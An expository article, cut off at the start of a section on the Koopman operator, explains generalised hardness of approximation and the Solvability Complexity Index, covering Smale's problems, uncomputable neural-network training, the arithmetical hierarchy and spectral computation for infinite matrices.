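# Generalised hardness of approximation and the Solvability Complexity Index: why some neural networks exist but cannot be computed

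## What does it mean that a computation has no guarantee?

Generalised hardness of approximation is a sudden jump in the difficulty of a computation when the user asks for slightly more accuracy. In the strongest form, an algorithm can find the answer to two digits, say, but no algorithm can find three digits on every input, however long it runs. Anders Hansen, Alexander Bastounis, Matthew Colbrook and their co-authors have proved that such jumps occur in linear programming, in sparse regression (a statistical method that explains data with as few variables as possible) and in the training of certain neural networks. They classify these problems with the Solvability Complexity Index (SCI), which grew out of the mathematician Stephen Smale's work on iterative algorithms.

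### Four claims about an answer

The theory depends on distinguishing four claims that people may mean when they call a problem "solved". All four hold for the square root of 2. The number exists, because x² is below 2 at x = 1, above 2 at x = 2, and passes through every value in between. An algorithm finds it by repeatedly halving the interval from 1 to 2. The square of the midpoint, 1.5, is too large, so the root lies between 1 and 1.5, and the algorithm next tests 1.25. The algorithm is fast, since twenty halvings bring the error below one millionth. Whoever runs it can also tell how accurate the result is, because the root always lies inside the current interval, so the error is at most the interval's width.

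Other problems have some of the four but not all. Every computer program, started on a given input, either stops or runs for ever, so the question "does it stop?" always has an answer. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives that answer correctly for all programs. A method can also be correct but too slow to use. Trying every possible divisor will factor any whole number, but for a number of 600 digits the search could take many times the age of the universe.

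Suppose someone runs an unknown program and reports "it does not stop" until the program stops, then changes the report to "it stops". This report ends up correct for every program, but while it reads "it does not stop", nobody watching can tell whether it is final.

### Algorithms, inexact input and input classes

From here on, an algorithm is a procedure that reads a finite amount of its input and always halts with an output. The report on the unknown program is not an algorithm, because it may never halt. Turing's 1936 paper also introduced the computable numbers. In modern terms, a real number is computable if some algorithm, given any whole number k, returns a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of it. The square root of 2 and π are both computable. Most real numbers are not, because one can list all algorithms in a sequence, but not all real numbers.

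Computers rarely receive real numbers exactly. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, which never ends, so the usual floating-point format keeps 53 significant binary digits and leaves an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The square root of 2 is irrational, so its digits never end or repeat in any whole-number base. Irrational numbers are common in practice. For example, they make up many of the entries in the matrices of the discrete cosine transform, which splits a signal into waves and is used throughout medical imaging.

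Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, therefore study inexact input. Their algorithm can request every number in the input with an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, for any k, in time that grows only polynomially with k. It never receives the exact number, and it must succeed whichever valid approximations it gets. Everyday software is more limited because it works with a fixed number of digits. An impossibility proof in this model therefore still holds for a machine that keeps more than the usual sixteen digits. But the model is also restrictive, because the algorithm cannot use the fact that an entry is exactly √2, as a person who knew it could.

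Whether a problem is computable also depends on how many inputs one algorithm must handle. If there is only one input and its answer is a computable number, some algorithm computes that number without reading the input, even if nobody knows which algorithm it is. The question becomes nontrivial when the same algorithm must succeed on every input in a set, called an input class and written Ω. A solution map, written Ξ, sends each input in Ω to its correct answer, or to the set of correct answers if there are several. Any correct answer is acceptable, and the error is the distance to the nearest one. The problem is computable if a single algorithm can take any input in Ω and any requested error, and return an answer within that error. Enlarging Ω can make the problem harder but never easier. An impossibility result applies to a particular class, so it may have no bearing on the inputs that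 a given user has.

### Minimisers, minimum values and condition numbers

Many problems in this field involve minimising something. In linear programming, one chooses non-negative quantities x₁, …, x_N to minimise a total cost while meeting a set of linear requirements. For example, a hospital kitchen might want the cheapest menu with enough protein and vitamins. In symbols, one minimises ⟨c, x⟩ subject to Ax = y and x ≥ 0, where c holds the prices, and A and y express the requirements. The minimum value is the lowest possible cost, and a minimiser is a menu that achieves it.

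A point where a function is close to its minimum value may be far from the minimiser. For example, the function f(x) = x²/10,000 has its minimum value of 0 at x = 0. At x = 10 the function equals 0.01, which is within 0.01 of the minimum value, but the point is ten units from the minimiser. Much of optimisation theory concerns the minimum value, which is reasonable for the kitchen because a different menu at nearly the same price does no harm. In medical imaging the minimiser is the picture of the patient and the minimum value has no use of its own, so Bastounis and colleagues prove their results about minimisers.

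The sensitivity seen in the example does not by itself determine whether an algorithm can solve a problem. Numerical analysts measure sensitivity with a condition number, which describes how much a small change in the input can change the answer. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. If the last number changes to 2.002, the solution becomes x = 0, y = 2. A change of one thousandth in the data moves each coordinate by 1 because the two equations describe nearly parallel lines. A large condition number is a sign that the user should supply more digits. But according to Bastounis and colleagues, some problems with bounded condition numbers cannot be solved by any algorithm, and some with infinite condition numbers can be solved quickly.

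### Smale's 9th problem

In the late 1990s the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, on behalf of the International Mathematical Union, asked several colleagues to propose problems for the coming century, as David Hilbert had done in 1900. Smale's *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century* (1998) proposed eighteen. Several of them reflect his view that algorithms deserved study in their own right, much as the solution sets of equations had in the twentieth century, and that numerical analysis needed firmer foundations.

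The 9th problem is to find "a polynomial time algorithm over the real numbers" that decides whether a system of linear inequalities Ax ≥ b has a solution. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual formal meaning of "fast", if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. "Over the real numbers" means that it runs on an idealised machine, introduced by Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Smale, that stores each real number exactly and performs each arithmetic operation in one step. Smale called the 9th problem the main unsolved problem of linear programming theory, and thought that counting arithmetic operations was the natural way to measure how much computation an algorithm needs in this subject.

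Fast methods already existed when Smale wrote, but none of them did all that he asked. George Dantzig's simplex method works over the real numbers and is fast on average, but Victor Klee and George Minty had found inputs on which it takes exponentially many steps. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method runs in time polynomial in the number of binary digits of the input. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that when the coefficients have more digits, the method may perform more operations, as well as longer ones. A typical running-time bound of this kind is n^3.5 · L² · log L · log log L, up to a constant factor, for n variables and L digits of input. If a single coefficient is √2, L is infinite and the bound sets no limit on the running time.

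A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this limitation, because the number of operations it performs is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints alone. Smale described the search for one as close to his 9th problem. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reported that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026. This is a major advance on speed, the third of the four claims. It does not affect the impossibility theorems, because the algorithm takes exact coefficients as input and the theorems concern coefficients that nobody can supply exactly.

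For that case, Bastounis and colleagues combined the 9th problem with a request Smale made elsewhere on the list, for models that "process approximate inputs and which permit round-off computations". They call the combined problem the extended Smale's 9th problem, and their answer shows that all four claims are distinct. There are classes of linear programming problems in which every problem has a minimiser, but no algorithm can compute one to a certain number of digits for every input. An algorithm can compute one digit fewer, but its running time has no upper limit. No algorithm can decide, in general, whether a given piece of software has computed the digits correctly.

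### Neural networks and universal approximation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A simple one multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, applies a fixed non-linear function such as max(0, t) to each result, and combines the resulting entries, called units, using further weights. Larger networks repeat these steps in layers. Training means choosing the weights from data, usually by gradient descent. The computer measures the network's error on examples, called the loss, and changes the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Training is therefore itself a minimisation problem, so all four questions apply to it.

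The universal approximation theorem answers the first question. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any positive error ε, some network with a single layer of such units stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved early versions in 1989.

In one dimension, we can see why by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal parts, marking the function's value at each dividing point, and joining the marks with straight lines. A network with n units of the form max(0, x − xᵢ) computes the resulting zigzag exactly, with one unit for each point where the slope is set or changes. If the function never changes by more than 10 per unit of length, 500 units keep the error within 0.01.

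This construction uses the function's value at any chosen point and a limit on how fast the function varies. A training algorithm normally has neither, because the function is unknown. For example, a hospital may have a few thousand scans with the matching images and want a network that is right about the next patient. The existence of an accurate network is not evidence that an algorithm can find it from those scans. In the abstract of a January 2021 talk, *On the foundations of computational mathematics, Smale's 18th problem*, Hansen (2021) announced extreme examples of this gap. For some problems of recovering an unknown from indirect measurements, a network that easily computes the solution exists, but current training techniques would need 10⁸⁰ data points to reach a success rate of even 1 per cent.

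Reports of such results often say that training has "no guarantee of convergence". Here the phrase means only that no algorithm reaches a required accuracy on every input in a class. Every algorithm fails on at least one input, though that input may differ between algorithms and each algorithm may succeed on a million others. This does not imply that gradient descent usually diverges. In practice the loss usually falls and then levels off, although the result may be far from a minimiser even when the loss is low.

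A computation without a guarantee can even support a mathematical proof. The computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on linear programming with inexact input. Bastounis and colleagues show that this type of problem is non-computable in general, but the particular cases the proof needed could still be solved.

### Smale's 18th problem and the claim about AI

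The last problem on Smale's list is "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Smale wanted several mathematical models of intelligence to show what the two kinds have in common and how they differ. The models would include problem solving, with systems of polynomial equations as a leading test case, as well as learning and continual interaction with the environment. Smale warned that exact arithmetic could give only limited understanding, which is why he asked for approximate inputs and round-off. He also thought that a good model should probably include randomness and had to account for the time a computation needs.

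The problem is far looser than the 9th. Smale had hoped for precise questions, preferably with a yes or no answer, but this one is neither precise nor a yes or no question. No single theorem could settle it, so a theorem about training algorithms can at most contribute to an answer.

In another talk abstract, Hansen compares the present mood in AI with Hilbert's optimism in the early twentieth century. Kurt Gödel and Turing later showed that mathematics cannot prove everything and computers cannot solve every problem, and Hansen predicts a similar outcome for modern AI. Hansen adds that those discoveries did not limit the impact of either field. Smale was more wary of the parallel, and doubted that Gödel's theorem could establish the limits of any kind of intelligence. The two positions are compatible, because Hansen's argument depends on the new theorems that Hansen predicts about AI, not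 on Gödel's.

For some problems, accurate neural networks exist that no training algorithm can compute, however long it runs. This has been proved for specific classes of inputs, when the algorithm receives those inputs inexactly. The result limits how reliable AI systems can be only to the extent that those classes resemble the inputs real systems receive.

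## How does the Solvability Complexity Index rank problems?

Some problems that no algorithm can solve are harder than others. In the earlier example of the unknown program, the report always ends up correct, although nobody can tell when. For harder problems, no procedure of this kind ends up correct on every input. The Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) ranks problems by the smallest number of limits, taken one after another, needed to get from the outputs of algorithms to the answer. The idea grew out of a question about polynomials that Smale asked in the 1980s.

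### Finding roots by repeating one rule

Newton's method searches for a root of a polynomial p, a number z with p(z) = 0. It replaces a guess z with z − p(z)/p′(z), where p′ is the derivative of p, and repeats this with the new guess. It usually converges very fast from a guess near a root, but may never converge from other guesses. For p(z) = z³ − 2z + 2, the guess 0 leads to 1, and 1 leads back to 0. Guesses close to 0 approach the same cycle instead of a root.

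Smale wondered whether some other rule avoids this. Ben-Artzi, Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Can Everything Be Computed?*, quote his question: "Is there any purely iterative generally convergent algorithm for polynomial zero finding?" A purely iterative method builds a single rational function (one polynomial divided by another) from the polynomial's coefficients, then repeatedly applies it to its own output. It is generally convergent if it succeeds for almost every combination of polynomial and starting point. More exactly, every failing combination must have successful ones arbitrarily close to it, and every combination close enough to a successful one must also succeed. Newton's method is generally convergent for quadratics but not for higher degrees.

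Smale conjectured that the answer was no. In 1987 Curtis McMullen proved that a generally convergent rule exists for degree three but not for any higher degree. The rule for cubics applies Newton's method to a different function with the same roots. For z³ + az + b, this function is (z³ + az + b)/(3az² + 9bz − a²). In the example above, where a = −2 and b = 2, the guess 0 now leads to −0.286, −0.937, −1.691 and then −1.769, which is the real root to three decimal places.

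Two years later Peter Doyle and McMullen showed that several rules in sequence can do what a single rule cannot. In their construction, which they called a tower of algorithms, the output of one generally convergent iteration helps to set up the next. For the quintic, the general equation of degree five, Ben-Artzi and colleagues describe a tower with three iterations:

1. The substitution y = x² − ux + v removes two terms from the equation. Finding the right u means solving a quadratic, which Newton's method can do.
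2. Another substitution, which needs the root of a second quadratic, turns the equation into z⁵ − 10Cz³ + 45C²z − C² = 0. Only the number C now varies from one equation to another.
3. A rational function that Doyle and McMullen designed for equations of this form finds a root z. Ordinary arithmetic then converts z into a root of the original equation.

Each iteration reaches its result only after infinitely many steps, so a computer has to stop the three iterations after n₁, n₂ and n₃ steps. Their final output approaches a root if n₁ goes to infinity first, then n₂, and then n₃. Towers of this type exist for degrees four and five, but not for degree six or above.

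These barriers depend on the permitted tools. A single generally convergent rule exists if the method may also use complex conjugation, which changes the sign of the imaginary part of a number. Newton's method is enough if the user may choose the starting points. John Hubbard, Dierk Schleicher and Scott Sutherland constructed, for each degree d, a set of at most 1.11 d (log d)² starting points from which Newton's method reaches every root of every polynomial of that degree. McMullen's theorem established that, with a fixed set of tools, a problem can be solvable with several limits but not with one. It does not imply that roots of polynomials are hard to compute.

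### From polynomials to infinite matrices

Hansen met the same phenomenon in computing the spectrum of an infinite matrix, where better tools do not remove it. The spectrum extends the idea of eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Ax = λx has a non-zero solution x. In quantum mechanics, it contains the possible energies of a system. An obvious approach is to compute the eigenvalues of the top left n × n corner of the matrix and let n grow, but the results need not converge to the spectrum. In the 1990s the mathematician William Arveson complained that there were "no proven techniques" for the general problem. Colbrook and Hansen (2019), in *The foundations of spectral computations via the Solvability Complexity Index hierarchy*, explain that the usual methods relied on one limit, and the general problem needs more.

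Hansen introduced the index in 2011, in a paper that showed how to compute the spectrum of any bounded infinite matrix with three limits. He left open whether fewer would be enough, and in 2015 Jonathan Ben-Artzi, Hansen, Olavi Nevanlinna and Markus Seidel proved that all three are needed. They also extended the definition to computational problems in general, which made the results of McMullen and Doyle early examples of the theory. Colbrook co-authored a later version of this work.

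### The four parts of a computational problem

The general theory describes a computational problem by four things. The first two are the already familiar input class Ω and solution map Ξ. The third is a metric space M, a set of possible answers with a distance d between them. The distance defines "error" and "limit". For yes/no questions, the distance between "yes" and "no" is 1, so a sequence of answers converges only if it eventually stops changing.

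The fourth part, Λ, is the set of permitted readings, each of which takes an input and returns one number. For an infinite matrix, a reading might be a single entry. For the inexact input that Bastounis and colleagues study, it is an entry with an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ. If two inputs A and B have different answers Ξ(A) and Ξ(B), at least one reading must differ between them, because otherwise no algorithm could tell them apart, however many limits it used.

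Changing any of the four parts can change the index. Ben-Artzi and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the edge of a cube that has the same volume as a cylinder of height 1 and radius r. The edge is the cube root of πr². Suppose an algorithm can add, subtract, multiply, divide and take roots, but can read only r. It cannot compute the exact edge in finitely many steps, because these operations cannot produce π from whole numbers, so it needs one limit. If the algorithm can also read π, it can compute the exact edge by multiplying and taking a cube root, and the index falls from 1 to 0.

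### General algorithms and towers

To prove that no algorithm succeeds, one needs a definition that leaves no algorithm out. A general algorithm is a function Γ from Ω to M that satisfies three conditions for every input A:

- It uses only a finite set of readings, written Λ_Γ(A).
- Its output depends only on the results of those readings.
- If another input B gives the same results on all of those readings, then the algorithm makes the same readings for B.

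The algorithm may choose each reading based on earlier ones, but the third condition prevents this choice from depending on information that the algorithm has not read. The algorithm may do anything with the numbers it reads, including applying functions that no computer can evaluate.

A tower of height k is a family of general algorithms with k indices. If Γ(nₖ, …, n₁; A) is the output for input A, the tower must satisfy

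lim(nₖ→∞) … lim(n₁→∞) Γ(nₖ, …, n₁; A) = Ξ(A) for every A in Ω.

The limit in n₁ comes first and the limit in nₖ last. The SCI is the smallest k for which such a tower exists. It is 0 if a single algorithm gives the exact answer on every input, and infinite if no tower of any height works.

For example, suppose an algorithm can read an infinite sequence of zeros and ones one entry at a time. Deciding whether the sequence contains a 1 has index 1. Checking the first n entries gives the correct answer in the limit as n grows. But no algorithm that stops after finitely many readings is always right, because if it answers "no" for the all-zero sequence, it also answers "no" for a sequence whose first 1 comes after every entry it read.

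The question "does the sequence contain infinitely many ones?" has index 2. To build a tower of height two, let Γ(n₂, n₁; A) be "yes" if the first n₁ entries include at least n₂ ones. As n₁ goes to infinity, the answer becomes "yes" exactly if the whole sequence contains at least n₂ ones. As n₂ then goes to infinity, the answer stays "yes" only if the sequence contains infinitely many ones.

One limit is not enough. Suppose that some sequence of general algorithms Γ₁, Γ₂, … always settled on the correct answer. On the sequence of all ones, some Γₙ answers "yes" after reading finitely many entries. If we keep the entries up to the last one it read and change every later entry to 0, only finitely many ones remain, so some later algorithm answers "no", again after reading finitely many entries. We then keep those entries as well and fill the rest with ones, so a still later algorithm answers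 "yes". Repeating these steps, with at least one new 1 in each round, produces a sequence with infinitely many ones on which the answers switch between "yes" and "no" forever.

The proof uses only the fact that each algorithm reads finitely many entries before it answers. This is true of a laptop, of the exact-arithmetic machine of Blum, Shub and Smale, and even of a hypothetical machine that could solve Turing's halting problem, so a lower bound for general algorithms applies to every machine. A tower of general algorithms may use operations that no computer has, so a useful positive result needs a tower of ordinary computer programs. The superscript G denotes general algorithms, and A denotes arithmetic ones, which use only arithmetic and comparisons. The strongest classifications combine a lower bound of type G with a tower of type A at the same height. Both sequence questions above have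 such classifications.

In *Foundational Analysis Of The Solvability Complexity Index*, Sorg (2026) stresses that only the functions with all k indices have to be algorithms, not those that remain after the first limit. If those functions also had to be algorithms, the outermost ones would already form a tower of height one, and no problem could have a finite index above 1.

In a tower of computer programs, one program must also produce all the outputs, with the indices as part of its input. Without this rule, any yes/no question about whole numbers would have a Solvability Complexity Index of at most 1. The nth program could contain a list of the correct answers for the first n numbers and output "no" for the rest. Each list is finite, so each program exists, and the answers converge, even though nobody would have a method for writing the lists.

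### The classes Δ, Σ and Π

The SCI hierarchy divides problems into finer classes than the index alone does. For example, bisection for a square root and the report on the unknown program both take one limit, but only bisection has a known error bound. In the table, each condition must hold for every input A in Ω, and the arrows ↗ and ↘ mean convergence from below and from above. For k limits, Γ(nₖ; A) is the result of taking all the limits except the last.

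| Class | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₀ | Exact answer, no limit | Γ(A) = Ξ(A) |
| Δ₁ | One limit with a known error | d(Γₙ(A), Ξ(A)) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ |
| Σ₁ | One limit from below | Γₙ(A) ↗ Ξ(A) |
| Π₁ | One limit from above | Γₙ(A) ↘ Ξ(A) |
| Δ₂ | One limit, with no known error required | Γₙ(A) → Ξ(A) |
| Δₖ₊₁ | At most k limits | SCI ≤ k |
| Σₖ | k limits, the last from below | Γ(nₖ; A) ↗ Ξ(A) |
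| Πₖ | k limits, the last from above | Γ(nₖ; A) ↘ Ξ(A) |

For algorithms that run on a computer, Δ₁ contains exactly the problems computable in the sense of the previous section. A user who wants an error below 0.001 can run Γ₁₀, whose error is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. If a problem is outside Δ₁, its class does not indicate how many digits an algorithm can still get right.

The arrows in the table make sense when the answers have an order. A Σ₁ algorithm for a number supplies lower bounds that rise towards it, and a Π₁ algorithm supplies upper bounds that fall towards it. If a problem has both, an algorithm can run both until their bounds are within 2⁻ⁿ of each other, so the problem is in Δ₁. For yes/no questions, "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1. A Σ₁ algorithm can then change its answer only from "no" to "yes", so its "yes" is final, while a Π₁ algorithm's "no" is final.

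If the answer is a set of points, such as a spectrum, Σ₁ and Π₁ rule out different errors. Colbrook and Hansen define Σ₁ so that every point in the nth output lies within 2⁻ⁿ of the true set, though the output may miss part of that set. In Π₁, every point of the true set lies within 2⁻ⁿ of the nth output, but some of the output may be spurious.

Each of these classes is larger than Δ₁ and smaller than Δ₂. The sequence question "is there a 1?" is in Σ₁, because a 1 cannot disappear once the algorithm has seen it, but it is not in Δ₁. The question "is there exactly one 1?" is in Δ₂ but in neither Σ₁ nor Π₁. An algorithm that checks the first n entries changes its answer from "no" to "yes" if it finds a 1, and back to "no" if it finds a second. It changes its answer at most twice, but in general neither a "yes" nor a "no" is guaranteed to be final.

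Ben-Artzi and colleagues prove that full error control is impossible when a problem's index is 2 or more for general algorithms, meaning that no algorithm can use the input to choose the tower's indices so that they guarantee a requested error. If an algorithm could choose indices with an error below 1/n for each n, the corresponding outputs would form a single sequence that converges to the answer, and the problem's index would be at most 1. A user can still run such a tower, and its output may be very accurate, but no algorithm can determine in general when to stop.

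This conclusion requires the index for general algorithms. Solving the quintic takes two or three limits in a tower of the Doyle–McMullen type, but other methods compute its roots with a known error.

One-sided guarantees are enough for some mathematical proofs. If someone conjectures that a certain region contains no part of a spectrum, a Σ₁ algorithm can refute the conjecture by producing a point well inside the region, even though it cannot determine whether it has found the rest of the spectrum. According to Colbrook and Hansen, the proof of Kepler's conjecture could rely on problems outside Δ₁ because it implicitly shows that they are in Σ₁. They give the same explanation for Charles Fefferman and Luis Seco's proof of the Dirac–Schwinger conjecture, which describes the lowest energy of large atoms. However, a Σ₁ algorithm may run for ever without finding the "yes" that a proof needs,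 and the absence of a "yes" is not evidence that the answer is "no".

### The halting problem

One limit is enough to answer the question "does this program stop?" Let Γₙ(P) be "yes" if program P has stopped within n steps, and "no" otherwise. Each Γₙ is an algorithm because running P for n steps always takes finite time. If P stops after 5,000 steps, the answer is "no" for n up to 4,999 and "yes" from then on. If P never stops, the answer is always "no". The answers therefore converge to the truth for every program.

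The halting problem is in Σ₁ because a program that has stopped cannot start again, so a "yes" is final. But a program P that is still running after any given number of steps may stop later. If an algorithm could work out from P a number of steps after which the answer was final, running P for that many steps would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The problem is therefore not in Δ₁, and its index is exactly 1 for towers of Turing machines, the standard model of a computer that works on finite strings of symbols. The opposite question, whether a program runs for ever, is in Π₁.

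A long run of "no" answers may be poor evidence that a program will run for ever. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number N from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to N have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. A program that tests each N in turn and stops at the first exception would run until it reached 906,150,257. Its answers before then would be no different from those of a program that runs for ever.

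The halting problem's index of 1 depends on the choice of Turing machines. A program is a finite text, so it can be encoded as a single whole number. A general algorithm can read that number and apply any function to it, including the one that gives the correct answer, so the halting problem has index 0 for general algorithms. Sorg shows that the same is true of every problem in which finitely many readings determine the answer. The sequence question "is there a 1?" is different because the obstacle is missing information, which extra computing power cannot supply. Sorg concludes that an index is meaningful only when the permitted readings and operations are specified.

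### The arithmetical hierarchy

In the 1940s, long before the SCI existed, Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks yes/no questions about whole numbers. It counts the alternating "there is" and "for every" phrases that come before a condition an algorithm can check. The halting problem for a program P can be written as "there is a number n such that P stops within n steps". It has one such phrase, a "there is", so it belongs to the class Σ₁. Questions that begin with "for every" belong to the Π classes.

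The question "Does the program P stop on every input?" takes two phrases to state, "for every input x" and "there is a number n such that P stops on x within n steps". It also takes two limits to compute. Let Γ(n₂, n₁; P) be "yes" if P stops within n₁ steps on each of the first n₂ inputs, and "no" otherwise. As n₁ goes to infinity, the answer becomes "yes" exactly if P eventually stops on all n₂ inputs. As n₂ then goes to infinity, the answer remains "yes" only if P stops on every input. This question is strictly harder than the halting problem, because even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide it for all programs.

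Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that this match between phrases and limits is exact. A question about whole numbers belongs to the class Δₘ₊₁ of the arithmetical hierarchy if and only if a computer program can reach its answer through m successive limits. (Δₘ₊₁ contains the questions that can be written in two forms with m + 1 alternating phrases, one beginning with "there is" and the other with "for every".) Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, describe the arithmetical hierarchy as a special case of the SCI hierarchy. The classes Δ, Σ and Π are the same in both hierarchies when the inputs are whole numbers, the answers are yes or no, and the algorithms are Turing machines.

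Every level of the arithmetical hierarchy contains problems that are not in any lower level, so there are problems with every finite index. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen construct one for each index from 2 upwards, using polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. A single problem that requires the answers at all of these levels has an infinite index.

For questions about whole numbers, the SCI hierarchy mostly redescribes known results. It adds a way to treat infinite or real-valued inputs and answers that are numbers or sets, as well as lower bounds that hold for every machine. Other theories also classify problems by limits. *On the computation of geometric features of spectra of linear operators* (2019) connects one case of the SCI hierarchy to the Baire hierarchy, which builds complicated functions from continuous ones by taking limits. Sorg connects a version of the index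 to Weihrauch degrees, which compare problems by whether a solution to one yields a solution to another.

The link with logic also helps to prove lower bounds in numerical analysis. Ben-Artzi and colleagues ask whether some column of an infinite table of zeros and ones contains infinitely many ones. The question has three alternating phrases: there is a column such that, for every number N, there is a row by which the column has contained at least N ones. Answering it takes three limits, even with general algorithms. To show that computing the spectrum of an infinite matrix is equally hard, one can encode such a question in the matrix's entries. Any method that computed the spectrum with fewer limits would then also answer the question with fewer limits.

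## Which problems in scientific computing need several limits?

Computing the spectrum of an infinite matrix takes one, two or three limits, depending on what the user knows about the matrix. The same is true of learning a system's behaviour from measurements. In both fields, people usually compute the eigenvalues of a finite matrix instead, and these may stay wrong however large the matrix is made.

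### False and missing eigenvalues

The obvious approach is the finite section method, which computes the eigenvalues of the top left n × n corner. A matrix that Ben-Artzi and colleagues use in a proof shows how this can fail. The matrix has square blocks of two or more rows along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each block has 1s in its four corners and zeros elsewhere, so a block of size three has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Every block has the eigenvalues 0 and 2, so the spectrum of the whole matrix is {0, 2}.

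If the n × n corner ends partway through a block, it contains the block's first 1 but not the other three. This gives the corner an eigenvalue of 1, which is not in the spectrum. If the blocks grow longer down the diagonal, almost every n cuts through a block, so the false eigenvalue keeps appearing as n grows.

Numerical analysts call this spectral pollution, and *Spectral Pollution* describes it as commonplace. More is known about where it occurs if the matrix is self-adjoint, meaning that it equals its conjugate transpose, as a real symmetric matrix does. The essential spectrum is the spectrum without its isolated eigenvalues of finite multiplicity. According to *Spectral Pollution and How to Avoid It* (2008), false eigenvalues cannot occur below or above the essential spectrum, but they can occur throughout any gap inside it. In the block example, the essential spectrum is {0, 2}, and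 the false eigenvalue lies in the gap. Physicists also look in such gaps for the energies that a defect adds to a crystal.

The finite section method can also miss almost all of the spectrum. For example, the shift matrix moves each entry of a sequence one place along, so that (x₁, x₂, …) becomes (0, x₁, x₂, …). Its spectrum is the disc of all complex numbers with absolute value at most 1. But its n × n corner has ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the corner's only eigenvalue is 0 for every n.

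### What each limit is for

A safer method tests one candidate number z at a time. If z is an eigenvalue of A, the length of Ax − zx, called the residual, is 0 for some vector x of length 1. At other points of the spectrum, it never reaches 0 but can come as close to it as one likes, either for A or for its conjugate transpose. Ben-Artzi and colleagues search for the smallest residual at each point of a grid, using three limits:

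1. They consider only vectors whose non-zero entries are among the first m, and read the first n rows of the matrix. As n grows, the residual takes in whole columns.
2. As m grows, the search covers longer vectors, and the smallest residual falls to its true value.
3. They keep each z whose smallest residual is below a threshold, and let the threshold fall to 0.

The first limit removes the false eigenvalue in the block example. Let x be the vector with a 1 at the position where a long block starts and 0s elsewhere. Until the algorithm reads the block's last row, Ax appears to equal x, so the residual at z = 1 appears to be 0. The last row contains another 1, which raises the residual to 1.

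The third limit is necessary because a small residual does not always mean that z is near the spectrum. The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 10,000) and (0, 0) has 0 as its only eigenvalue. Yet it sends x = (1, 0.0001) to (1, 0), so the residual at z = 1 is 0.0001.

Computing the spectrum of a bounded matrix, which stretches every vector by at most some fixed factor, takes all three limits in general, but extra information reduces the number. If the matrix is self-adjoint, the smallest residual at z equals the distance from z to the spectrum, so the threshold does not need a separate limit and two limits are enough. Two are also enough if the user knows how fast the entries decay away from the diagonal, because this determines how many rows to read for each m. If the matrix is self-adjoint and the user knows the decay rate, one limit is enough.

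For example, in a tridiagonal self-adjoint matrix, all non-zero entries lie on the diagonal or next to it, so the first m + 1 rows contain everything that affects the residual. Each computed residual is an upper bound on the distance from z to the spectrum, so this problem is in Σ₁.

One limit is also enough for compact matrices, because their finite corners approximate them with an error that tends to 0 uniformly over all vectors of length 1. But *Computing Spectral Measures and Spectral Types* (2019) places this problem outside Δ₁, so no algorithm can guarantee a chosen accuracy. After reading finitely many entries, all of them zero, an algorithm cannot distinguish the zero matrix, with spectrum {0}, from a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 3 further down the diagonal, with spectrum {0, 3}.

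Many problems in quantum mechanics have enough structure to be solved with one limit. They concern the Schrödinger operator, which depends on a function called the potential. If an algorithm can read the potential at any point, Ben-Artzi and colleagues show that one limit is enough for a large class of potentials that grow to infinity. Rösler (2019), in *On The Solvability Complexity Index for Unbounded Selfadjoint Operators and Schrödinger Operators*, proves the same for potentials that are 0 outside a bounded region.

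Other questions about the same matrices are harder. Separating the essential spectrum from the rest takes two limits even when computing the spectrum takes one. For a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, the essential spectrum contains 0 exactly if there are infinitely many zeros, and the previous section showed that this kind of question needs two limits. *On the computation of geometric features of spectra of linear operators* proves that deciding whether the spectrum of a self-adjoint matrix has total length 0 takes four limits. Deciding whether the finite section method can produce false eigenvalues in a given region takes three. Computing the spectrum of a self-adjoint matrix takes only two, so in general it is easier to compute the spectrum by another method than to check whether the finite section method has failed.

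### Why one limit fails for self-adjoint matrices

The blocks with ones in their corners also show why computing the spectra of self-adjoint matrices needs a second limit. Suppose the outputs of some algorithms Γ₁, Γ₂, … converged to the spectrum of every self-adjoint matrix. Take the matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 1 in the top left corner. Its spectrum is {0, 1}, so some Γₖ outputs a point close to 1 after reading finitely many entries, all within the first N rows and columns.

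Adding three more ones completes a block with more than N rows. This changes none of the entries that Γₖ read, so Γₖ still outputs a point close to 1, although the spectrum is now {0, 2}. Placing a single 1 immediately after the block changes the spectrum to {0, 1, 2}, so a later algorithm must also output a point close to 1. Completing this second block with ones beyond the entries that the later algorithm read makes its output wrong too.

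Repeating these steps forever produces a matrix that consists entirely of complete blocks. Its spectrum is {0, 2}, but infinitely many of the algorithms output a point close to 1, so their outputs do not converge to the spectrum. A small change to a self-adjoint matrix moves its spectrum only slightly, so this failure does not come from sensitivity to errors. It occurs because the algorithms have no bound on the length of the blocks. If the user knows that all entries more than d places from the diagonal are 0, no block can have more than d + 1 rows, and the construction no longer works.

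### The Koopman operator

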